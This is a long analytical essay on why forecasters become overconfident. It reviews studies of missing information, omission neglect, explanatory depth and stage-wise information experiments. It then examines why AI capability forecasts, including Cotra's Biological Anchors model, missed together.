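The higher confidence of people with half the information has a similar explanation. A sensible reader who saw three arguments for one side and none for the other would be fairly sure of that side if she thought they were a fair sample, while a reader who saw three for each side should be close to undecided. If the first reader made an error, it was failing to suspect that somebody had selected the arguments.

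The adequacy scale is also imprecise, because four of its five items concern the quality of the information and only one concerns the quantity. An article can be relevant and believable but incomplete. People gave more modest answers when asked more directly. They rated their grasp of the key details at about two-thirds of the maximum, said they still had some questions, and put their curiosity about a second article at 70 out of 100. They knew they didn't have everything, but they didn't rate half the information as less adequate than all of it.

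The school's choice had no right answer, so nobody can say whether 71% confidence was too high. The experiment also used only one hypothetical story, with nothing at stake. The same team found similar results in an earlier experiment on the merger decision, but there seems to be no independent replication yet.

### Thinking about what is missing

*Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies that used trivia questions, which have right answers, to test whether neglecting missing information makes people overconfident. Most earlier research had attributed overconfidence to how people handle the evidence they have, such as looking mainly for facts that support their preferred answer. Walters and colleagues proposed that people also give too little thought to evidence they lack.

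In the first study, 134 students answered two-option questions, such as which of two US presidents held office first, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For three of the questions, they also listed the reasons for their confidence. They later rated how much each reason concerned something they knew ("Jackson is known as one of the best presidents") or something they didn't know (how long ago he was president). On these three questions, the students were 67.4% confident on average and answered 62.2% correctly.

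Students who gave more thought to unknowns were less overconfident. Each extra point on the seven-point scale from known to unknown was associated with about 3.1 percentage points less confidence and 3.8 points less overconfidence. How strongly a student's reasons favoured the chosen answer explained only 2% of the variation in confidence, and adding the ratings of unknowns raised this to 15%. But the direction of causation is unclear, since a student who already feels unsure will naturally write down more things she doesn't know.

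The other two studies address this problem by telling people what to think about. In the second, 254 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles answered eight questions with four options each. Before stating their confidence, one group listed two missing facts that would help them decide. Another group used an established technique, "consider the alternative", and listed two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right. A third group listed nothing. To encourage honesty, two randomly chosen participants received a bonus that depended partly on their Brier score.

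The third study had 250 participants and used questions with two options. Everyone answered ten questions without listing anything and then ten more using one of the two techniques. The researchers drew the questions at random from a large database, so they couldn't have picked tricky ones. Dorst had criticized some tests of overconfidence for doing that.

| Study and condition | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
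|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no list | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Study 2, missing facts | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Study 2, reasons for an alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Study 3, before listing missing facts | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
| Study 3, with missing facts | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |
| Study 3, before listing reasons for an alternative | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
| Study 3, with reasons for an alternative | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |

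Listing missing facts reduced overconfidence by 8 points in the second study and 4.7 in the third. The third study's result is easier to interpret because the whole reduction came from lower confidence. In the second study, nearly half of the reduction came from a rise in correct answers that could easily be due to chance.

In the second study, considering the alternative left confidence unchanged but raised the share of correct answers by 6.6 points, perhaps because some people found better reasons for another option and switched to it. The gain did not reappear in the third study. The data support the conclusion of Walters and colleagues that listing missing facts was better at lowering confidence, but don't clearly show that it was better at reducing overconfidence, since the difference in overconfidence between the techniques was not statistically significant in either study.

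A technique that made everyone less confident would worsen the calibration of people who were already underconfident. To check for this, the researchers sorted the third study's questions by subject, using answers from the group that later considered the alternative so that chance errors in the other group's answers couldn't produce a false improvement. Listing missing facts cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on presidents, atomic weights and the calories in food and drink, where people were too confident. People were well calibrated or slightly underconfident in five other subjects, including life expectancy and state populations. Their underconfidence in those subjects rose from 2.6 points to 3.9, a change small enough to be chance.

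This is encouraging, but the evidence that the technique does not lower the confidence of underconfident people is weak. The difference between the two effects was 7.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 14.8, which just includes zero. The interval for the second set of subjects is also consistent with a drop in confidence of about six points. It matters whether the effect is selective, because people who have just written down two things they don't know may take that as a hint to state lower confidence, whether or not they were overconfident.

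The technique can only bring up known unknowns, meaning missing facts that a person can name when asked. Walters and colleagues give the example of judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons before the 2003 invasion. An intelligence analyst who forgot to ask about enriched uranium would probably think of it if asked to list what she didn't know, but a person who has never heard that nuclear weapons need it can't list it. Likewise, a reader of the one-sided school article could have guessed that merging had drawbacks, but would have had trouble guessing which ones the researchers had left out.

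### Omission neglect

Consumer researchers had been studying a similar failure for decades under the name omission neglect, meaning insensitivity to missing information about a product. A shopper who reads about four good features of a pen but learns nothing about four other important ones should hold a moderate opinion of it, but she often forms a strong one. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this happens. She may not notice that information is missing, or she may guess it from what she has read, such as by assuming that a beautiful product also works well.

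People who know a type of product well are less prone to omission neglect, because they already know what information matters and can check whether the description includes it. Telling people that something is missing also reduces omission neglect.

Mantel and colleagues tested whether a good mood also helps people notice missing information. In their first experiment, 39 students did a word-association task with either cheerful or neutral words and then read about a pen with four good features. The cheerful students were less interested in buying it (3.8 on a seven-point scale, against 5.0 for the others). They also gave lower ratings to four features that the description had left out, such as ink that doesn't smear (4.3 against 5.1), while the two groups gave almost equal ratings to the features they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign that the cheerful students had noticed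 the missing information.

That is weak evidence, since it comes from 39 students. The rating question was also ambiguous. It asked how good or bad each feature was, and smear-proof ink is a good feature whether or not this pen has it. The fourth experiment was a better test because it compared complete with incomplete descriptions. Mood made a difference only when important information was missing, which suggests that people can react to an omission nobody has pointed out to them.

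### Making up one's mind early

People also overestimate how much information they will use to make a decision. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, Klein and O'Brien (2018) showed 207 people an unfamiliar style of painting. Some viewed 40 paintings one by one and reported when they had decided whether they liked the style. Others saw small pictures of the whole set and one full-size example, then predicted how many paintings they would need to decide. The second group predicted about 16, but the first group needed between three and four. The first group had to view all 40 paintings regardless of when they decided, so they could not finish early by deciding quickly.

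The pattern was the same in most of the other six studies. People expected to need 3.6 small cups of a vegetable juice to form an opinion, but needed 1.5. They expected to see more than five low grades in a row before calling someone a bad student, or five similar lapses before condemning a neighbour, but on average they did so after three or four. Business students wrote an average of 3.8 essays for a job application, trying to match the number a hiring manager would want to read, but the managers made up their minds after 2.1.

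The weakest of the seven studies compared unmarried people's guesses about how long they would take to recognise a future spouse with married people's memories of how long they took. The difference in days was just short of statistical significance, and further from it once Klein and O'Brien controlled for age, gender and ethnicity. The painting result has stronger support. FORRT's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of Klein and O'Brien's work, which succeeded in a 2024 project where only 14 of 26 findings held up.

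Deciding early is sometimes reasonable. The paintings were all much alike, so people learned little from a fourth after seeing three. In another study, people earned money by guessing the winners of US Senate elections from photographs of the candidates. They got about 15 of 20 right whether they saw each pair for one second or five. When a longer look cost part of their winnings, 60% still paid for one, without any benefit. They overvalued the extra information. In UChicago News' *Why people make up their minds sooner than they realize*, O'Brien said that people find it hard to know in advance when more information will help.

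Deciding early is more worrying when the question is complicated. Someone who intends to read ten reports on a policy may form a view after two and skim the rest, while believing that the view rests on all ten. Klein and O'Brien didn't test this kind of case. They expect people to gather more evidence when the stakes are high, and say that future experiments should vary both the stakes and how much the pieces of evidence differ.

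### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can know many facts about something and still overestimate how well they understand it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote a step-by-step account of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

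Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the basic effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Its cause is less clear. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* raises the possibility that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. If participants first read the question that way, some of the drop in their ratings reflects a change in how they interpret the question.

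The drop may also partly reflect a general loss of confidence. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* cites recent evidence that people might lower their rating of how well they understand one thing after trying to explain something else. Someone who struggles to explain a zipper may then feel less sure about how snow forms, even though she hasn't found a gap in what she knows about snow.

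The best-known extension of the idea, to politics, has not held up. In 2013 Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a policy works became more moderate about it. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated the work in three preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but it did not make their positions less extreme or reduce how much they favoured their own political side. FORRT lists a 2023 replication by Walker and colleagues, who found more extreme positions among people who had set out their understanding of a policy.

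So people can discover that they understand less than they thought and still keep the same opinion. That is a reason for caution in generalizing from *Known Unknowns*, which shares three of its four authors with the 2013 paper. Its trivia studies show that people lower a stated probability after listing missing facts, but not that they would do the same for a belief they care about.

### How the four effects differ

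Suppose an analyst wants to forecast how many radiologists hospitals will employ in 2035, and reads a company's report on the accuracy of its AI system. If she considers the report a sufficient basis for a forecast, she has the illusion of information adequacy. If she rates the system highly without noticing that the report leaves out rare diseases, she shows omission neglect. If she planned to read ten reports but settled on a number after two, she made the error Klein and O'Brien describe. If she feels sure she knows how hospitals decide to replace staff until she tries to write down the steps, she has the illusion of explanatory depth.

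The illusion of information adequacy and omission neglect overlap so much that they may be the same failure measured in two ways. Gehlbach and colleagues asked people to judge their own information, while the consumer researchers mostly ask people to judge the product. The other two effects are easier to separate. An analyst who stops after two reports may know that two are not enough, and an analyst who can explain every step of a hospital's hiring may still not know its budget.

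The remedies differ as well. Reading the missing arguments changed many people's minds about the school, but another report wouldn't help an analyst who has already decided and only skims it. Writing out an explanation can show people that they understand a mechanism poorly, but it won't tell them a fact that someone else is keeping secret.

None of these experiments tested forecasts about AI. The trivia studies come closest, because Walters and colleagues could compare people's confidence with the right answers. But every trivia question already had an answer, and the missing facts were things like the size of a car's engine, which anyone could look up. A forecast about AI in 2030 depends partly on private company data and partly on events that haven't happened. Forecasters may be aware of both gaps and still not know how much to lower their confidence, so listing unknowns may not reduce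 their overconfidence by the same five or eight points.

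## What more information does to confidence and to accuracy

A forecaster who notices that she lacks important facts will usually look for more, but finding them may not reduce her overconfidence. In experiments going back to the 1960s, people who received more information became much surer of their answers, while their accuracy rose only slightly or not at all.

### Experiments that add information in stages

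In the best-known of these experiments, a researcher divides the facts about a case into batches. The participant reads the first batch, answers a question and states how likely the answer is to be right. She then does the same after each remaining batch, answering the same question every time.

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an early study of how more information affects confidence and accuracy in 1965. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, he recruited eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. They read one man's life story in four chronological parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about him. Each question had five options, so guessing would have given 20% correct.

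In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to investment researchers, Slovic (1973) described a similar study of eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' past records. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes the procedure. Each handicapper saw a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he most wanted. He then predicted the top five finishers in 40 past races, with the horses' names removed, at each of the four levels of information.

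*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies, one of them on American college football. The psychologist Art Markman describes the football study in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). People who knew the sport well predicted the winner and margin of each game without knowing which teams were playing. They started with six statistics about each team and received six more at each of four further stages.

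The table combines these results with Oskamp's published averages and the handicappers' figures from jasoncollins.blog's *Additional information*.

| Task and information received | Correct | Average confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life story, part 1 | 26% | 33% | 7 |
| Life story, parts 1–2 | 23% | 39% | 16 |
| Life story, parts 1–3 | 28% | 46% | 18 |
| Life story, all four parts | 28% | 53% | 25 |
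| Horse races, 5 variables | 17% | 19% | 2 |
| Horse races, 10 variables | 17% | 24% | 7 |
| Horse races, 40 variables | 17% | over 30% | over 13 |
| Football, 6 statistics | 63% | 68% | 5 |
| Football, 30 statistics | 67% | 79% | 12 |

Hard questions can make sensible people look overconfident, as Dorst argued, but Oskamp's participants answered the same questions at every stage, so difficulty alone can't explain why the gap between their confidence and accuracy grew. A better objection is that they all read about one man. If the details of his later life happened to be misleading, even a sensible reader would have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The racing and football studies are less open to this objection because they used many races and games.

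The handicappers' average accuracy stayed flat, but their individual results differed. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) quotes a passage from Slovic's talk saying that three of the eight became less accurate with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. The study is also too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Eight people predicting 40 races makes 320 predictions at each level of information, and even if all of these were independent, the margin of error on 17% would be about four points either way. That margin is still much too small to explain the gap of more than 13 points between confidence and accuracy.

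Slovic's design also made a large gain in accuracy unlikely, because the handicappers first received the variables they valued most. They had good reason to expect little from the last 20 variables, yet their confidence kept rising. Repetition may have contributed to the rise too, since someone who gives the same answer four times may become surer of it without learning anything. Measuring the effect of repetition would require a control group that answers again with no new facts.

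In the football study, accuracy rose by four points and confidence by eleven. Markman treats the gain in accuracy as no real change, but Tsai and colleagues claim, more carefully, that confidence increases more than accuracy does. Four extra points could still help a bettor who didn't overestimate the gain.

### Why confidence outruns accuracy

Much new information repeats what people already have. A football team that gains many yards usually also scores many points, so someone who knows the yardage learns less from the points total than they might expect from seeing the two listed separately in a table.

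Suppose several statistics measure how good a team is, all are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. The average of n such statistics is then as precise as the average of 2n/(n + 1) independent ones. Five are equivalent to 1.67 independent statistics and 40 to 1.95, and no number of them is equivalent to two. Someone who goes from five to 40 gains 17% more evidence, but if she treats the statistics as independent, she will think she has eight times as much.

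Similarly, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence argues that most of the information analysts receive in intelligence reports is either more detail on factors they have already considered or facts about things that hardly affect the outcome. Neither improves accuracy much, but both increase confidence because the conclusion seems to rest on a lot of data. Analysts gain more from correcting a wrong figure for a factor that matters, or from learning that they had been watching the wrong factors.

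People also find it hard to combine many facts. In studies, experts tend to rely on a few major factors while believing that they weigh many. The CIA chapter describes an experiment in which stock-market analysts predicted how much 50 shares would rise, then said how much weight they had given each type of information. A statistical model fitted to their predictions described their method better than their own explanations did. One suggested reason is that experts remember having thought about every factor at some point but forget that they rarely considered more than one or two at once.

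Slovic also found that when his handicappers judged races a second time, they often changed their rankings, and did so more when they had more variables. These changes are random error, which could cancel out any accuracy gained from the extra variables. Tsai and colleagues conclude that people don't lower their confidence to allow for these limits on their judgment.

People can also fit new facts to a conclusion they have already reached. Markman points out that statistics rarely all agree, so a longer list gives people more chances to pick the ones that suit their story. Someone who has decided that a team has a strong defence can probably find three statistics out of 30 to support that, and the story then feels better supported than it did with a list of six. According to the CIA chapter, intelligence analysts more often form a picture first and then select pieces to fit it than gather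 pieces until a picture emerges, although they sometimes compare their work to assembling a mosaic.

If this explanation is right, facts that plainly don't fit should make analysts less confident, and the chapter notes that contradictory information can do this. Confidence therefore depends on how consistent the information seems as well as how much there is. Ten reports that seem to agree may make an analyst surer than twenty that openly conflict.

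### When extra information lowers accuracy

In the studies above, extra information at worst left average accuracy roughly unchanged. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, found a case where it lowered accuracy. In four experiments, people predicted the winners of professional basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half also saw the teams' names.

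Basketball fans who knew the teams' names were more confident in their predictions and believed the names had improved them. But knowing the names made fans less accurate, because they paid less attention to the statistics and tended to back familiar teams against the odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less.

The harm depended on several conditions. The statistics were already good evidence, since a team that leads at half-time usually wins. The names drew attention away from the statistics and brought to mind impressions of famous teams, which felt like knowledge but were less reliable than the score. People who had given the names a small weight and otherwise kept their method would probably have lost little accuracy.

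A familiar name can help someone who has no better information. Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, asked Turkish students who knew very little about English football to predict English matches. They chose teams whose name or city they recognised, and did about as well as English students who knew the game. Recognition works here because successful teams get more coverage abroad, but it would have been a poor reason to ignore a half-time score.

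The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* reports a finding by Kwanho Suk and colleagues that people who bet on a match's exact score are worse at picking whether a team will win, lose or draw than people who bet only on that outcome. The article attributes this to reliance on more detailed information. But the two groups made different predictions and may have known the same facts, so the result is better evidence about the effect of making detailed forecasts than about the effect of having detailed information.

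### Political experts

If extra facts add so little, people who have spent a career collecting them may not forecast much better than people who haven't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's situation staying the same, improving or getting worse.

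On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts forecasting within their own specialty were no more accurate than experts forecasting outside it. Undergraduates who had read only short briefings did clearly worse than both groups. So some knowledge improved accuracy, but the improvement stopped well before the level of a specialist.

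Well-known experts were more overconfident than obscure ones. Fame may make people more confident, or journalists may prefer guests who are already confident, because bold predictions make better television than caveats. Both could be true, and in either case an expert's fame is no reason for viewers to trust the forecast more.

The experts' style of reasoning predicted their accuracy better than their politics or credentials did. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels to distinguish "hedgehogs," who explain most events with one big idea, from "foxes," who draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, where they knew the most, as one would expect if people use extra knowledge to defend a story. But Tetlock measured reasoning styles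 with a questionnaire and couldn't assign them, so his study doesn't prove that hedgehogs would forecast better if they learned to reason like foxes.

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge of a field, gained through experience or training, that leads to better and repeatable performance. By this definition, many of Tetlock's participants had the knowledge but weren't expert forecasters. Knowledge may improve forecasts more in other fields. AI specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI advances that occurred, though this may only be because they expected more AI progress in general.

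### What feedback contributes

In a review of research for intelligence agencies, the National Academies name meteorologists, expert bridge players and professional handicappers as experts who are well calibrated. They identify feedback as central to learning how much confidence to have. Without orderly feedback, both experts and lay people tend to be overconfident.

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Suppose she gives a 90% chance of rain 100 times in a year, and it rains on 70 of those days. If the days are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in a million years, so she can be sure her 90% is too high. A political analyst who makes ten five-year forecasts has to wait five years for the results, and ten results are too few to check her confidence.

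The weather forecaster can also learn which signs to trust, if she records what she saw each time. This is harder in politics. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence says that analysts get little systematic feedback, and that even when an event they predicted happens, they seldom know whether it happened for the reasons they gave. An analyst who was right by luck may then become more attached to a bad theory.

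Feedback is probably not the only reason weather forecasts are good. Meteorologists also have computer models and long records of how often it rains, and they answer the same question every day. It is also unclear why Slovic's eight handicappers were well calibrated with five variables but overconfident with 40, since professionals normally see the whole chart. One possible reason is that at a racetrack they can also see the current odds, which would warn them when other bettors disagree.

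Forecasters of AI benchmarks learn how accurate they were within about a year, much sooner than Tetlock's experts often did, but they get only a handful of results at a time. AI methods also change quickly, so a lesson from 2022 may be out of date by the time a forecaster has enough results to be sure of it. Someone forecasting the arrival of human-level AI gets no direct feedback until it arrives.

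### When new information does help

Forecasters still have reason to read. The Hypermind forecasters who underestimated AI's 2023 exam scores did so partly because they missed or underweighted a public warning that their median was too low. Heeding that warning would have helped them more than reading a dozen general articles on AI.

New information improves a forecast when it is diagnostic, meaning it is more likely to appear if the event will happen than if it won't. The size of the improvement also depends on how much of the information is independent of what the forecaster already knows. Bayes' rule combines these two requirements by multiplying the existing odds of the event by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the new evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

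Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, that an AI company will release a new model this month. A newspaper then reports that the release is coming. She judges such a report to be four times as likely if the release is coming as if it isn't, so her odds rise to one to one, or 50%.

The next day a second newspaper carries the same story. If its reporter had confirmed the story independently, the analyst could multiply the odds by four again, giving four to one, or 80%. But the reporter copied the first article and would have done so whether or not the story was true, so the second report has a likelihood ratio of one and the probability should stay at 50%. If the analyst counts the copy as new evidence and moves to 80%, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.34.

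Many reports fall between a copy and an independent report. The second reporter might have talked to another employee who attended the same meeting as the first reporter's source. His story would rule out a few errors, such as a misheard date, but not a change of plan after the meeting. If, given the first report, his story is 1.5 times as likely to appear when the release is coming as when it isn't, the analyst should move from 50% to 60%.

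The error grows quickly with the number of copies. If five newspapers print the story and all got it from one source, the correct probability is still 50%, but an analyst who treats each report as independent evidence will be 99.6% sure.

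## Why forecasts about AI tend to miss together

Many misses about AI may share a single cause. Forecasters tend to read the same published results, extend the same trends and borrow figures from the same few models, so one error can affect nearly all of them. Superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) both underestimated all four AI outcomes, and most LEAP panelists later underestimated progress on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. People who count such misses as independent evidence can become far too confident in the conclusions they draw from them.

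### Unpublished results and future methods

AI companies test their systems before they publish anything, so outsiders forecast from results that are already old. For example, in its report on Anthropic, METR found an acceleration dating from October 2025, so much of the evidence must have existed by August 2026. That month the AI Futures Project, which didn't have that evidence, still thought a speed-up that large was very unlikely.

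A company may be holding back a breakthrough or a failed training run, and a forecaster who can't tell which should widen her range without moving the middle of it. She will do so only if she remembers that such private results exist, and in the school merger study, people who read half the arguments felt as well informed as those who read them all. Access to private results doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since company leaders presumably had it and several of them still predicted too much.

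Forecasters find it harder to allow for a discovery that nobody has made yet. In 2020 the best evidence suggested that a neural network with twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns) needed about 74% more training data. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the data should double as well. Ajeya Cotra notes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that her forecasting model had relied on the older figure.

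The new figure raises the amount of computation that advanced AI needs in her model, which makes the predicted date later. But one reader objected that a discovery that makes good models cheaper to train should make the date earlier. So forecasters can learn of the same discovery and still disagree about whether to move their predicted dates earlier or later.

### Choosing a trend and reading a curve

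Even forecasters who have all the published data must decide which period's trend to extend. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that began in 2024 or return to its earlier pace. He often forecast progress about halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low. He also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

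Suppose a benchmark score will reach 30% by the end of the year if the slower trend continues and 60% if the faster one does, and both are equally likely. A forecast of 45% minimises the expected squared error, but neither trend would produce that score. A forecaster who gives an 80% interval of 40% to 50% will probably miss whichever trend continues. Her interval should run from about 30% to 60%, or slightly wider. If a hundred forecasters choose the midpoint as she did, they will all miss on the same side.

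Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, not just one from 10% to 12%. This doubling rule works only for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double. Over the whole range, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

Doubling the odds of a correct answer at regular intervals produces a simple S-shaped curve. The table compares this curve with a straight line through its first two points.

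| Time since first result | Score if the odds double every three months | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 months | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 9 months | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| 18 months | 56.6% | 13.5% |
| 27 months | 91.3% | 19.3% |

The straight line is much too low for most of the curve, but extending a recent rise in the same way gives forecasts that are too high near the top. The score rises from 39.5% to 56.6% between months 15 and 18. Someone who extends that rise will expect a perfect score before month 27, when the curve has reached only 91.3%.

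Researchers usually design a new benchmark to be hard for current systems, so most forecasts start near the bottom of the curve, where extrapolating in a straight line gives underestimates. The AI Digest survey loosely fits this pattern. Its respondents' forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, which started at 35% and 24.5%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 71.7%. But their forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, which started at 24%, so the curve can't be the whole explanation.

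Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He is again judging himself, but both corrections make sense regardless of his later record.

### The Biological Anchors model

Cotra's forecasting model, Biological Anchors, is a good case for studying how such errors enter a forecast, because she wrote down every input. She released a draft in September 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the model the landmark forecast of its kind from the early 2020s in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

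Cotra's model estimates when an AI project could afford enough computation to train a "transformative" AI system, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew this number, so she used the human brain as a reference and gave weights to six guesses, called "anchors".

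| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network that runs as much computation as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same computation as a brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
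| Medium horizon | Like the short horizon, but with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Like the short horizon, but with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI system has improved it. GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and even the lowest of the six anchors was about 100,000 times that number. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept the other 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low.

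She then estimated how fast AI projects would close the gap. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, the three trends together multiply effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) by about 2.5 each year.

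The result was a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The inputs that proved wrong

Much of the model has held up. Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computation would keep improving AI, and her figures for spending and prices were close to what happened. Her largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she assumed would grow by about 30% a year. In 2025, John Crox compared a later version of the model with measurements by Epoch AI and found that efficiency had been growing by about 200% a year.

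At 30% a year, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient in five years. At 200%, they become 243 times as efficient, a difference of about a factor of 65. Cotra's model implies that effective computation grows by a factor of 2.5 a year after 2025, and at that rate it takes between four and five years to make up the difference. This error alone therefore makes the forecast at least four years too late, and later still if the fast trend continues.

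Cotra based her figure mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 system, and found that the amount had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower trend, reasoning that large groups of researchers can make quick progress on a narrow test, but nobody can work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

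Cotra's cautious adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving every 16 months amounts to growth of 68% a year, so she would have been far too low even if she had used the study's figure unchanged. The rest of the error comes from using image recognition as the guide. Alexander cites later research that found the rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so progress on it was a poor guide to the harder task of building the best new AI systems.

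Cotra acknowledged this weakness in the report, writing that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Acknowledging it didn't improve the forecast, because the model still required a number, and her range of two to three years for each halving was too narrow to reflect how little she knew.

The starting price of computation was also wrong. In her 2022 update, Cotra concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. By the same arithmetic, that moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier. She also now thought that AI would only have to automate most AI research to transform the world, rather than almost everything that remote workers do. Her median moved ten years earlier, to about 2040, but not all of that shift was error, because she was now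 forecasting a less demanding milestone.

Nobody can know yet whether Alexander is right that the model's conclusion was 20 years too late, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts still put the median date for a related milestone at 2050. But researchers have already measured algorithmic progress and the price of computation, so those inputs can be scored now.

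### How one model's errors spread

An error in one report does less damage if other forecasters work independently, but many did not. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that two later models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, used Cotra's method to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Like Cotra, he underestimated algorithmic progress, so their errors were not independent.

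When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to spread the main charts on social media. One reader's review nonetheless argued that everyone should derive their dates from variations on her model rather than average its result with those of other methods. Sharing a model lets people see exactly where they disagree. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, for example, puts different inputs into the model and gets a median of 2036. But if everybody follows the advice, a fault in the model's structure will affect every forecast, and averaging them won't remove it.

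Social pressure can also move forecasts together. Cotra suspected that she was revising too slowly because a large revision makes one's earlier judgment look worse to other people. She also felt pressure toward earlier dates. Most people in her social circle expected transformative AI soon, and in two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early. She admitted that she should have been more curious about the views of outsiders, such as economists, most of whom would have said that her dates were too early. Neither pressure has much to do with how fast AI is improving, and it is hard to say which was stronger.

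### Uncertainty about the model itself

The Biological Anchors forecast was very wide. Its anchors ranged from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, and it gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 but a 90% chance only by about 2100 or later. Much of that width came from uncertainty about how much computation AI would need. When algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed, the whole distribution had to move earlier despite its width.

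The 10% that Cotra had set aside didn't help either, because it covered only the chance that AI needs far more computation than the anchors suggest. A model's distribution includes only the possibilities that somebody has put into it, and Epoch AI points out that Cotra's model also left out new technologies, such as computers that use light, and outside events that could halt AI research.

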